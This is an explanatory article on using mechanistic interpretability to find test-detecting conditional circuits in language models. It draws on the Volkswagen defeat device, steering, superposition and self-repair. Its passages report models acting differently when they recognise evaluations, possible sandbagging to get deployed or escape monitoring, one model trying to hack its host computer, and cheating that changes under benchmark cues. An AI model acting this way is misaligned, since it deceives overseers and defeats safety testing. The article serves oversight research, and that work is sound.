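# Can mechanistic interpretability find an if-else circuit for conditional behaviour in a large neural network?

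## What would count as an if-else circuit in a network

An if-else circuit would be a small part of a neural network that computes whether a condition holds and selects one of two behaviours depending on the result. The name comes from programming, where an if-else statement makes a computer do one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false. Interest in whether large language models contain such circuits comes mostly from safety testing, because some models behave differently when their input looks like a test. A developer who could find the part of the network responsible could see what activates it and what it changes. Finding it would be a task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

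Analysts have already recovered one such conditional from ordinary software. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of circumventing its emissions tests. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reverse-engineered the program that controls the diesel engine and found a variable that was 1 for a test and 0 for the road. The program set it to 1 at start-up if temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits, then checked for reasons to reset it to 0. Regulators publish the speed profile of each test, so the program could compare the distance driven so far with the distance a car on a test would have covered. Once the car no longer matched any stored profile, the program set the variable to 0. For some profiles, later versions also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees from centre.

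The program used different engine settings for each value. When the value was 1, it added a fixed correction to the amount of fuel injected; when it was 0, the correction depended on engine speed. The variable could also change how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust lowers nitrogen oxide emissions but puts more soot into the filter. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

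Once Contag and colleagues understood how the defeat device worked, they could automate the search for it. Their tool searched code, without running it, for pairs of distance curves that matched known test cycles, and flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images. They also had internal documents that an outsider would not normally get, which circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. These came from Bosch, which makes the engine's electronic control unit and develops its software, and they set out the logic in block diagrams. Even there, the test variable is labelled only as an "acoustic condition". Regulators had tested the cars only from the outside, on a dynamometer, a rig that holds a car in place while its wheels turn. Kirill Levchenko, one of the study's authors, said in a UC San Diego news release that this kind of testing "is just not enough anymore".

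### From firmware to a neural network

Decompilation turns machine code back into a readable program. It works on firmware because a programmer wrote the condition explicitly in the source code. For a language model, developers design the training process rather than the internal workings, and training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well. Decompiling a network would mean translating those weights into a readable program with the same input-output behaviour.

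*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to this. In reverse engineering, the analyst breaks the network into parts, guesses what each part does, and tests the guesses. In concept-based interpretability, the analyst starts with an idea, such as "this is a test", and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it. The tool that flagged the 406 firmware images was concept-based in this sense, since it looked for a device that its makers had already taken apart by hand. The review's practical standard for understanding a network is that knowledge of the mechanism should let someone predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or accomplish something else with it, such as controlling it more precisely.

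A toy case helps with the vocabulary. Suppose a language model answers in French if the user's message contains the word "bonjour" and in English otherwise. Like nearly all current language models it is a transformer, a type of network built from repeated layers. It reads the message as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so that "bonjour" might be one token or two. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through the layers one after another. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

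vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads produce the attention output, which moves information between positions. One head might copy information about "bonjour" from the start of the message to the final position, where the model picks its next token. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work at a single position. Each takes a weighted sum of the residual stream there and passes it through a nonlinear function. One neuron might stay near zero until the information about "bonjour" arrives, then raise the probability of French words. The model's activations are the values of its heads, neurons and residual stream for a particular input.

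A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. In the toy case, it might consist of the head that fetches "bonjour" and the neurons that favour French. To be an if-else circuit, it would need a condition variable and a gate. The condition variable is an internal quantity that encodes whether "bonjour" has appeared, and the gate is the step where that quantity determines the language of the reply.

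Real networks are seldom this tidy. Early work looked for the meaning of individual neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing, as do attention heads. A concept more often corresponds to a direction, a line in activation space along which its strength varies. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the activations of three neurons average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 over many texts about cats, so the line from zero through that point is a candidate for the cat direction. No single neuron stands for cats, and each can take part in other concepts. Researchers call this a distributed representation. They call it superposition when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

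### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from activations. For the toy model, an analyst would record activations on messages with and without "bonjour" and fit a weighted sum that is positive for one group and negative for the other. Probes take little compute to train, but they are easy to over-interpret, because a probe picks up a correlation in its training texts and the network may not use that information. Astral Codex Ten adds that a probe is biased towards the contexts its makers happened to try, so one built from texts about pet cats might miss cats in a biology paper or in a metaphor.

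A sparse autoencoder lets an analyst look for concepts without naming them in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and must be able to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept, so an analyst browsing the toy model's features might find one that is active only on French greetings. According to Astral Codex Ten, features have proved vaguer than they first looked, and different teams mapping the same model have reported different results.

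Researchers intervene on activations to test what causes what, because reading them cannot settle it. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, they could save a head's output while the toy model reads "bonjour, what time is it?", paste it into a run on "hello, what time is it?", and check whether the reply comes out in French. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting that head's output to zero to see whether "bonjour" still brings a French reply. Steering adds, removes or resets a direction. If *h* is the residual stream and *v* is the French direction, researchers can replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and the model may then answer an English message in French.

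In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used steering to address test recognition. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the company suppressed features linked to concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases its misaligned behaviour increased.

Steering can also have unexpected effects, because a feature that is active during a behaviour may help restrain it. Anthropic's later Mythos model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these episodes. Astral Codex Ten reports that blocking those features made the model more aggressive, because they had been contributing to reasoning of the form "this is risky, so I should not do it".

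### Why the question arises for language models

A model has evaluation awareness when it represents, or says, that it is being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses frontier models, uses the term for cases where an AI system detects that it is in an evaluation. "Detects" and "recognises" here mean that the information is present in the activations or the output, and they leave open whether the model notices anything in the way a human would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness that a model states in its output or written reasoning from awareness visible only internally. The post also uses "evaluation invariance" for the degree to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it takes itself to be tested. A model could recognise every test and still be perfectly invariant, and it would then have a condition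 variable but no gate.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe, and that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence about alignment. Relying on a model to mention the test is a poor safeguard. Anthropic draws the main case studies on its Alignment Science Blog from runs in which the model does not say it is being evaluated, but cautions that this is far from enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the worst case: if models can often tell that they are being audited, and can conceal misalignment when they can tell, auditors should not expect to detect it.

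Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on an evaluation. According to Business Standard, the Anthropic report considers that humans might instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or that a model might do so without instruction, for example to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model could sandbag without evaluation awareness by underperforming on a topic wherever it comes up. But a model that fails dangerous-capability tests and performs well elsewhere needs some way to distinguish the two situations.

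A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and tied to a trigger, the input text that switches it on or off. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers often plant backdoors to create model organisms, which are models given an unwanted behaviour so that others can study it, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease.

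A backdoor resembles the Volkswagen firmware more closely than evaluation awareness does, because somebody chose the trigger and trained both behaviours. An analyst who claims to have found the mechanism can therefore check it against a known answer. When a model comes to recognise tests through general training, nobody has chosen the condition, and the link from recognition to behaviour may be loose. Anthropic's guess about Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer, is that recognising an evaluation may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient to it. If so, recognition may reliably change the model's behaviour without anything a programmer would call a branch.

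### Four criteria

If a model behaves differently on tests, its activations must differ between tests and other inputs, because its output depends only on its weights, its input and some random sampling. The form of that difference is an open question, and it helps to consider four properties separately.

1. Readable: an analyst can read a condition variable from the activations.
2. Localised: the condition variable sits in few components.
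3. Causal: changing the condition variable alone switches the behaviour.
4. Two-valued: the variable acts as a switch with two settings, and not as a graded influence.

The Volkswagen variable had all four properties. It had an address in memory, a single block of logic computed it, its value determined the engine settings, and it was always either 0 or 1. In a network, each property needs its own evidence.

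A readable variable may still encode something other than what the analyst had in mind. Contag and colleagues searched the software of a Fiat 500X for Volkswagen's device and found a timer instead. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test, it purged its nitrogen oxide trap less often. In the early 1990s, General Motors had used the air conditioning in its Cadillacs in a similar way, because regulators ran their tests with it off. Both designs relied on something that correlated with whether the car was being tested, rather than detecting a test directly. A network's condition variable could likewise be closer to "this scenario looks contrived" or "this is formatted like an exam question". A probe trained to detect tests would then appear to work until someone tried it on a realistic test or a contrived-looking real task.

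Localisation is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed number of components that counts as few. A single direction is not necessarily localised, because it runs across thousands of dimensions of the residual stream, and dozens of heads and neurons in different layers may each have contributed a little to it. The relevant components are those that compute the condition variable, since anything written into the residual stream is available to every later layer. The gate needs a separate count, because a network could compute the condition in a few components and use it in many. In Volkswagen's code, for example, one block computed the test variable, but the program checked it at many points across the engine's control software.

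To show that a variable is causal, an experimenter holds the input fixed and changes the variable in both directions. Setting it to "test" during an ordinary task should produce the test behaviour, and setting it to "not a test" during an evaluation should produce the ordinary behaviour. Showing that this variable alone is responsible is harder, because a large enough push along almost any direction will disrupt a model. The change therefore has to leave unrelated abilities intact, and a random push of the same size should have no comparable effect. It can also be unclear how much of the variable an intervention has removed. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Mythos, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody can tell from this result whether the intervention removed 1% of the awareness or all of it, so we don't know how the model would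 behave with none.

Changing the prompt is easier than intervening on a network's activations, but it gives weaker evidence about the network's internals. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance on safety evaluations. Telling it what the evaluation was for did make a difference, and the correct objective and an incorrect one moved performance in opposite directions. One reading is that these models' behaviour depends on what the test is for rather than on whether there is a test. That variable has many possible values, so it would need more than two branches. Another reading is that the model had already recognised the test, so telling it added no information. Prompts alone cannot distinguish between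 these readings, but an intervention on the activations might.

The last criterion, that the variable has two values, is the easiest to misjudge from behaviour. Activations are continuous, so no variable in a network will be exactly 0 or 1. A two-valued variable would cluster around two levels across many inputs, and the behaviour would jump at some threshold as an experimenter moved the variable from one level to the other. With a graded influence, the behaviour would shift a little with each step. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial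 environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even if it holds, it is consistent with both a two-valued variable and a graded influence, because the same average rate could result whether the line switched the variable in most runs and did nothing in the rest, or made cheating somewhat less likely in every run.

Four yes-or-no properties allow sixteen combinations, though fewer matter in practice because an experimenter has to locate a variable, at least roughly, before changing it. That still leaves many answers to "is there an if-else circuit?" besides yes and no. A probe may reliably read test awareness from a model that doesn't use it. A variable may be readable and causal, yet spread through every layer and graded in its effect. Or ablating three attention heads may abolish a behaviour while nobody can say what the heads compute. In the toy model, those heads might determine whether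 the model answers in French, or they might only be needed for writing French at all. The ablation would look equally decisive in both cases.

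## How a transformer can compute a conditional, and spread it out

A transformer can choose between two values in its MLP layers, in its attention heads, or in both. Either method needs only suitable weights, so the architecture allows an if-else circuit. MLP neurons come closest to a programmer's if-else statement, because two of them can make the choice exactly.

### A gate made from two neurons

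The simplest nonlinear function in common use for MLP neurons is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

Suppose the residual stream holds a condition variable *c*, equal to 1 on a test and 0 otherwise, along with two values *f* and *g*. The network should output *f* on a test and *g* the rest of the time. If both values lie between 0 and some upper limit *M*, two neurons can do this:

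output = ReLU(*f* − *M*(1 − *c*)) + ReLU(*g* − *Mc*)

When *c* is 1, the first neuron subtracts nothing from *f* and passes it on. The second subtracts *M* from *g*, which leaves a number no greater than zero, so it outputs 0. When *c* is 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second passes on *g*. With *f* = 3, *g* = 2 and *M* = 10, the gate behaves like this:

| *c* | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
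|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(3 − 0) = 3 | ReLU(2 − 10) = 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | ReLU(3 − 0.5) = 2.5 | ReLU(2 − 9.5) = 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 5) = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | ReLU(3 − 10) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 0) = 2 | 2 |

The gate selects exactly one branch when *c* is 0 or 1, but not at values in between. For any *c* from 0.2 to 0.7, both neurons are off and the output is 0, which neither branch would produce. The width of this range depends on the weights. With *M* = 3, the smallest limit that works here, *c* = 0.5 gives 1.5 from the first neuron and 0.5 from the second, so the output is a blend of the branches. An experimenter who steers a condition variable halfway may therefore see half the behaviour or a broken model, and neither result shows how the gate works at its normal settings.

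A large *M* also magnifies small errors. In the table, an error of 0.05 in *c* costs 0.5 in the output. A network can avoid this by cleaning up the condition first, which takes two more neurons:

clean *c* = ReLU(*k*(*c* − 0.5) + 0.5) − ReLU(*k*(*c* − 0.5) − 0.5)

With *k* = 10, every value of *c* below 0.45 becomes exactly 0 and every value above 0.55 becomes exactly 1. Values in between give intermediate results. Many transformers use a smooth version of the ReLU, such as the GELU, so their gates can only approximate this behaviour.

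In this example *f* and *g* are single numbers. Two behaviours such as answering in French and answering in English differ in many numbers at once, and this design needs a pair of neurons for each number. Switching an entire residual stream of 4,096 numbers would take 8,192 neurons, all taking the same *c* as an input.

### Attention as a soft selector

An attention head chooses among positions in the text. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can look at, and multiplies the query by each key to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions. For two candidates whose scores differ by Δ, the weight on the favoured one is

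weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of 0 between the two positions' attention scores gives each a weight of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives the favoured position 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993. If the query contains the condition variable, the gap can be +5 on a test and −5 otherwise, so the head copies almost entirely from one position or the other. The less favoured position always keeps some weight. Halfway between the two settings, the head outputs an even blend.

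Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a trained head that works much like this. They trained small models on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero, which makes the circuits easier to trace. One task was to close a list with one bracket or, if the list sat inside another list, with two. An early head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and the size of the average tracks the depth of nesting. A later head uses this average in its query to make something close to a yes-or-no decision. In a flat list, the resulting attention score falls far below that of an attention sink, which absorbs the head's attention when nothing else scores highly, and the head adds almost nothing. In a nested list, the score rises far above the sink's and the head writes a signal for the double bracket.

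Because the circuit's early head takes an average, its signal shrinks as the list gets longer, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The condition variable measures how densely open brackets occur in the text, so the label "this list is nested" would be correct only for short lists.

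### Why training produces slopes

A conditional in a program is a step function, so its output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Gradient descent has trouble producing a step because it adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in that weight would alter the model's error. On the flat parts of a step, a tiny change alters nothing, so the gradient gives no direction for moving the threshold. Gao and colleagues faced this problem when they extracted their circuits. They wanted a mask that either kept or deleted each part of the network, and to train it they had to use the slope of a smooth curve in place of the step's slope.

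Training can make a smooth curve steeper, with diminishing returns. Suppose the favoured candidate in the attention example is the right one, and the error is the negative logarithm of its weight. The push to widen the gap is then proportional to 1 minus the weight. This difference is 0.27 at Δ = 1 and 0.007 at Δ = 5, so the push becomes about 40 times weaker. A weight of exactly 1 would need an infinite gap. Many developers also penalise large weights during training, which tends to shrink the gap.

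Whether a steep slope acts as a switch depends partly on the inputs. If nearly all texts give a gap close to +5 or −5, the variable is two-valued for practical purposes. If many give a gap near 0, perhaps because they are realistic tasks with a few contrived details, the same weights produce a graded influence. So the fourth criterion from the previous section, that the variable has two values, can only be judged for a specified set of inputs. A variable that looks two-valued on an evaluation suite and ordinary chats might take intermediate values on the cases in between.

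### Superposition

So far the condition has been a single number *c* that the next layer can read directly. In a real network, it is usually a direction, which overlaps with other directions under superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this overlap in small networks and explained when it is useful. They trained each network to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the original list.

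With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

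Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings for its neighbours shift slightly. If features are rarely active together, the shifts are small, and a ReLU with a negative offset can discard them. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far their toy results would carry over to real models.

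Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory since then, write the reading of a feature as a sum of signal and cross-talk. For a condition *c* stored along a direction of length 1, and leaving out any remaining noise:

reading = *c* + sum over other features of (overlap × strength of that feature)

For random directions in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/*m*, so two directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1. Their contributions are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of features, giving √100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16. The condition has size 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, so the natural threshold is 0.5. The noise would have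 to be more than three times its typical size to push a reading across the threshold, which happens in about 0.07% of cases if the noise is normally distributed.

The error rate depends heavily on how much else is active:

| Other active features | Typical noise | Readings on the wrong side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

These figures are for random directions and independent features. Training may arrange the directions better than chance, or worse than chance for features that often occur together.

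In the same example, looking at a single coordinate would reveal almost nothing about the condition. The condition typically changes any one number in the vector by 1/64, while the other 100 features together move it by ten times as much. Someone guessing from that number whether the condition holds would be right about 52% of the time. Elhage and colleagues give another reason not to look at single coordinates. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would produce a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates.

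A condition can be spread over 4,096 numbers and still have two settings. As Shi and colleagues point out, if the error in a yes-or-no feature always stays below one half, thresholding at one half recovers the feature exactly. Superposition is therefore largely compatible with the criterion that the variable has two values. It does make the variable harder to localise, at least among neurons and coordinates, and unreadable to anyone who inspects these one at a time. The next layer may undo some of this, because a single neuron there could take its input from the whole direction and apply the threshold. Its output would then be as localised as the Volkswagen variable.

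Superposition can also make a probe score poorly on a feature that the network represents. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A ReLU applied to the stored number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second, except when both are active and cancel out. If each is active 5% of the time, this recovers about 95% of each feature's variation. The best linear readout recovers half of it, however rare the features are. Since most probes are linear, a poor probe score does not show that a condition is absent.

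Testing cause and effect also becomes harder. Pushing the residual stream along the condition's direction by an amount α typically shifts the reading of every other feature by about α/64. A push of 1 is enough to switch the condition on and is harmless. A push of 10 typically shifts the others by about 0.16, and in a network with 100,000 stored features, around 70 would go from zero to above the threshold of 0.5. If the model's behaviour then changed, one of those 70 features might be responsible.

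### Computing with shared neurons

Neurons can share the work of computing a conditional as well as storing it. Many conditions worth looking for combine simpler ones, such as "this is a test AND the question is about pathogens". Shi and colleagues describe a design by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features in one layer. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features, with an offset of −1, so it is active only if at least two of them are present. The next layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. Other features will activate some of those neurons by coincidence, but rarely enough for the average to be reliable. Each neuron therefore helps to detect many pairs instead of acting as the gate for one.

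The design proves that such a layer can exist, but the guarantee holds only for very large networks. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, one factor in the required width is already about 25 billion. In suitable layers with random weights, the right linear readout can recover the AND of any two features, so a probe for "test AND pathogens" could succeed even on an untrained network.

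There is less evidence that training finds shared gates. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When they penalised squared errors, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 imperfectly. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the experimenters then moved one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output moved to match in every pair they tested. A shared code can therefore be distributed and still allow clean intervention, if the analyst has worked out which neurons belong together. An earlier version of the task had seemed to produce sharing under squared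 error, but Bhagat and colleagues linked its apparent advantage to linear mixing in the target.

A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons took on several features even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. By chance, the random starting weights made one neuron more responsive to several features, and training left it that way. Such neurons make a condition variable similarly hard to trace in practice.

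### Conditions with many contributors

Besides being stored in superposition within a layer, a condition can be computed by many components. Suppose 50 attention heads each respond to a different sign that the model is being tested, such as multiple-choice formatting, a placeholder name or suspiciously round numbers. Each head adds 0.02 to the condition variable, which reaches 1 when all the signs are present. The gate has a threshold of 0.5.

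Removing any one head leaves the variable at 0.98, and the behaviour stays the same. An analyst would have to remove more than half of the heads to change it. The sharp threshold makes each head's contribution harder to detect, because a graded gate would have shown a 2% change. So even when a variable meets the two-valued criterion perfectly, single ablations may not reveal which components compute it. Having many small contributors most directly affects localisation, but it also makes single ablations a poor test of cause. The variable remains readable, since a probe can read the total.

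Ablation and patching can give conflicting results for the same components. For example, two heads might each write 1 during a test and 0 otherwise, feeding a gate with a threshold of 0.5. Setting one head to zero during a test lowers the total from 2 to 1, and the model still behaves as if tested. Copying one head's output from a test into an ordinary run raises the total from 0 to 1, and the behaviour switches. Ablation suggests that neither head matters, while patching suggests that each controls the behaviour. Both results are accurate because one active head is enough to trigger the behaviour, so neither is necessary when both are active. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks with two or more such components, where patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating any one does not.

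Ordinary training seems to produce larger circuits than a task requires. When Gao and colleagues compared their sparse models with standard ones of equal overall performance, the standard models' circuits for the same simple Python tasks were about 16 times larger. Those tasks were much easier than recognising a test.

In larger models, a decision can be concentrated in a few neurons and still depend on the rest of the network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons (just one in Llama-3-8B) that carried a large share of the verdict. Giving those neurons the values they would have had on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin by which the models favoured the right answer over the wrong one. The rest of the network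 supplied the other 43% to 47%, so the average margin across true and false statements still favoured the right answer.

### Self-repair

Later layers sometimes compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier component, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts with factual answers, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much it added directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and recalculated the contributions.

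In one example, after McGrath and colleagues removed the contribution of layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than before. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, the later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. Later attention layers raised the answer's score more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading candidate's score, lowered it less. The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent might occasionally break components by itself, but did not test this.

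Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed individual attention heads, using text like the models' training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that remains after the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the model did better without the head.

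Part of the repair needs no backup mechanism. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with reservations about the precision, that this can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Some neurons also partly cancel the output of earlier heads. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

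A more speculative explanation is iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer improves it. Several heads can do the same job, and the output of the first one to do it also acts as a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, a later head does the work instead. The evidence is mixed. Rushing and Nanda found heads that contribute less when their own output is fed back to them, which fits the idea, but heads that perform very basic operations, such as looking at the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

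The best-documented case is how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

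If a test-recognition circuit had backups like these, an analyst could find its main heads, remove them, see the behaviour persist, and wrongly conclude that the heads were not involved. This is why self-repair mainly threatens the causal criterion. It also affects localisation, because a circuit that accounts for the intact model's behaviour can leave out the parts that take over when an experimenter intervenes. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when the analyst examines components one by one in the intact model. They propose removing the known heads first, then looking for components whose removal does more damage than before. On the Mary and John task, this separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored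 0.67. But their method requires already knowing the main heads, and when the researchers started from the wrong ones, the score fell to about 0.40.

Some circuits have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) deleted the connections it had identified as the circuit for animacy (the distinction between living and non-living things) and ran the same search on the remaining connections. The search found almost nothing in any of the four models. It could have missed a backup made of many weak connections, because it looks for small circuits.

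Researchers disagree about whether self-repair involves anything switching on. In one of McGrath and colleagues' toy models, self-repair is literally a conditional that adds nothing if the earlier component's output is intact and otherwise supplies the missing value. Gong and colleagues likewise describe backups that are dormant until needed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that an ordinary ablation cannot show that a component switches on, because it tests only a single point. At that point, a component that responds in proportion could give the same result as one that switches on.

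Instead, they changed the main true-or-false neurons in steps. They call the setting λ, with λ = 1 for the neuron's normal value, 0 for the midpoint between its values on a true and a false version of the statement, and −1 for its value on the opposite version. A component that switches on would stay flat and then jump. What they found was close to a straight line:

contribution of a later component = constant + γ × λ

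Of 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope γ. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they always oppose the main neurons, but less strongly when an experimenter weakens the signal. Seven heads in the Mary and John circuit followed the same pattern. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings held out of the fit, though other smooth curves might have predicted them equally well. Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off. If this account is right, ablation makes these components look like backups that respond to damage, but their weights implement a fixed rule under which they oppose the main neurons more strongly when the signal is stronger.

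## What limits the search for a circuit

A network may contain an if-else circuit that analysts fail to find. Their tools lose some of the information in the activations, and several different circuits may pass the same tests. An exact search can take too long to be practical, and somebody may have hidden the behaviour on purpose. Researchers have responses to all four problems, though some are more convincing than others.

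### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector *x* into the list of feature strengths *f*. The decoder stores one direction for each feature and adds these up, in proportion to their strengths, to rebuild the vector:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *Df* + *d*

*E* and *D* are grids of weights, and *b* and *d* are offsets. In a common version, training adjusts all four to minimise

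loss = (distance between *x* and rebuilt *x*)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. TopK autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

This loss does not reward features for matching concepts or for being used by the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a side effect called feature absorption. If a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with "e" and another for "elephant", the second implies the first, so the autoencoder can lower its penalty by not activating the first on "elephant". The first feature then activates on words beginning with "e" except "elephant". A feature for "this is a test" could have similar gaps. If the dictionary also had a feature for multiple-choice exams, the general test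 feature might stay at zero on these exams, and an analyst who took it for the condition variable would conclude that the model did not recognise them as tests.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. When GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of the error, so the features miss some structure systematically. Analysts can restore the model's normal behaviour by adding back everything the features miss as an "error node". If the condition variable were in that node, an analyst could see that the node mattered without learning what it encoded.

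The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the texts used to train it. Autoencoders trained on a model's general pretraining data usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. An autoencoder trained on few evaluation transcripts might likewise have no feature for being tested. Even a perfect dictionary of features describes activations rather than the weights that act on them, so it could supply the condition variable, but the analyst would still have to find the gate that uses it.

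The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets those weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than ones trained with a sparsity penalty. They conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

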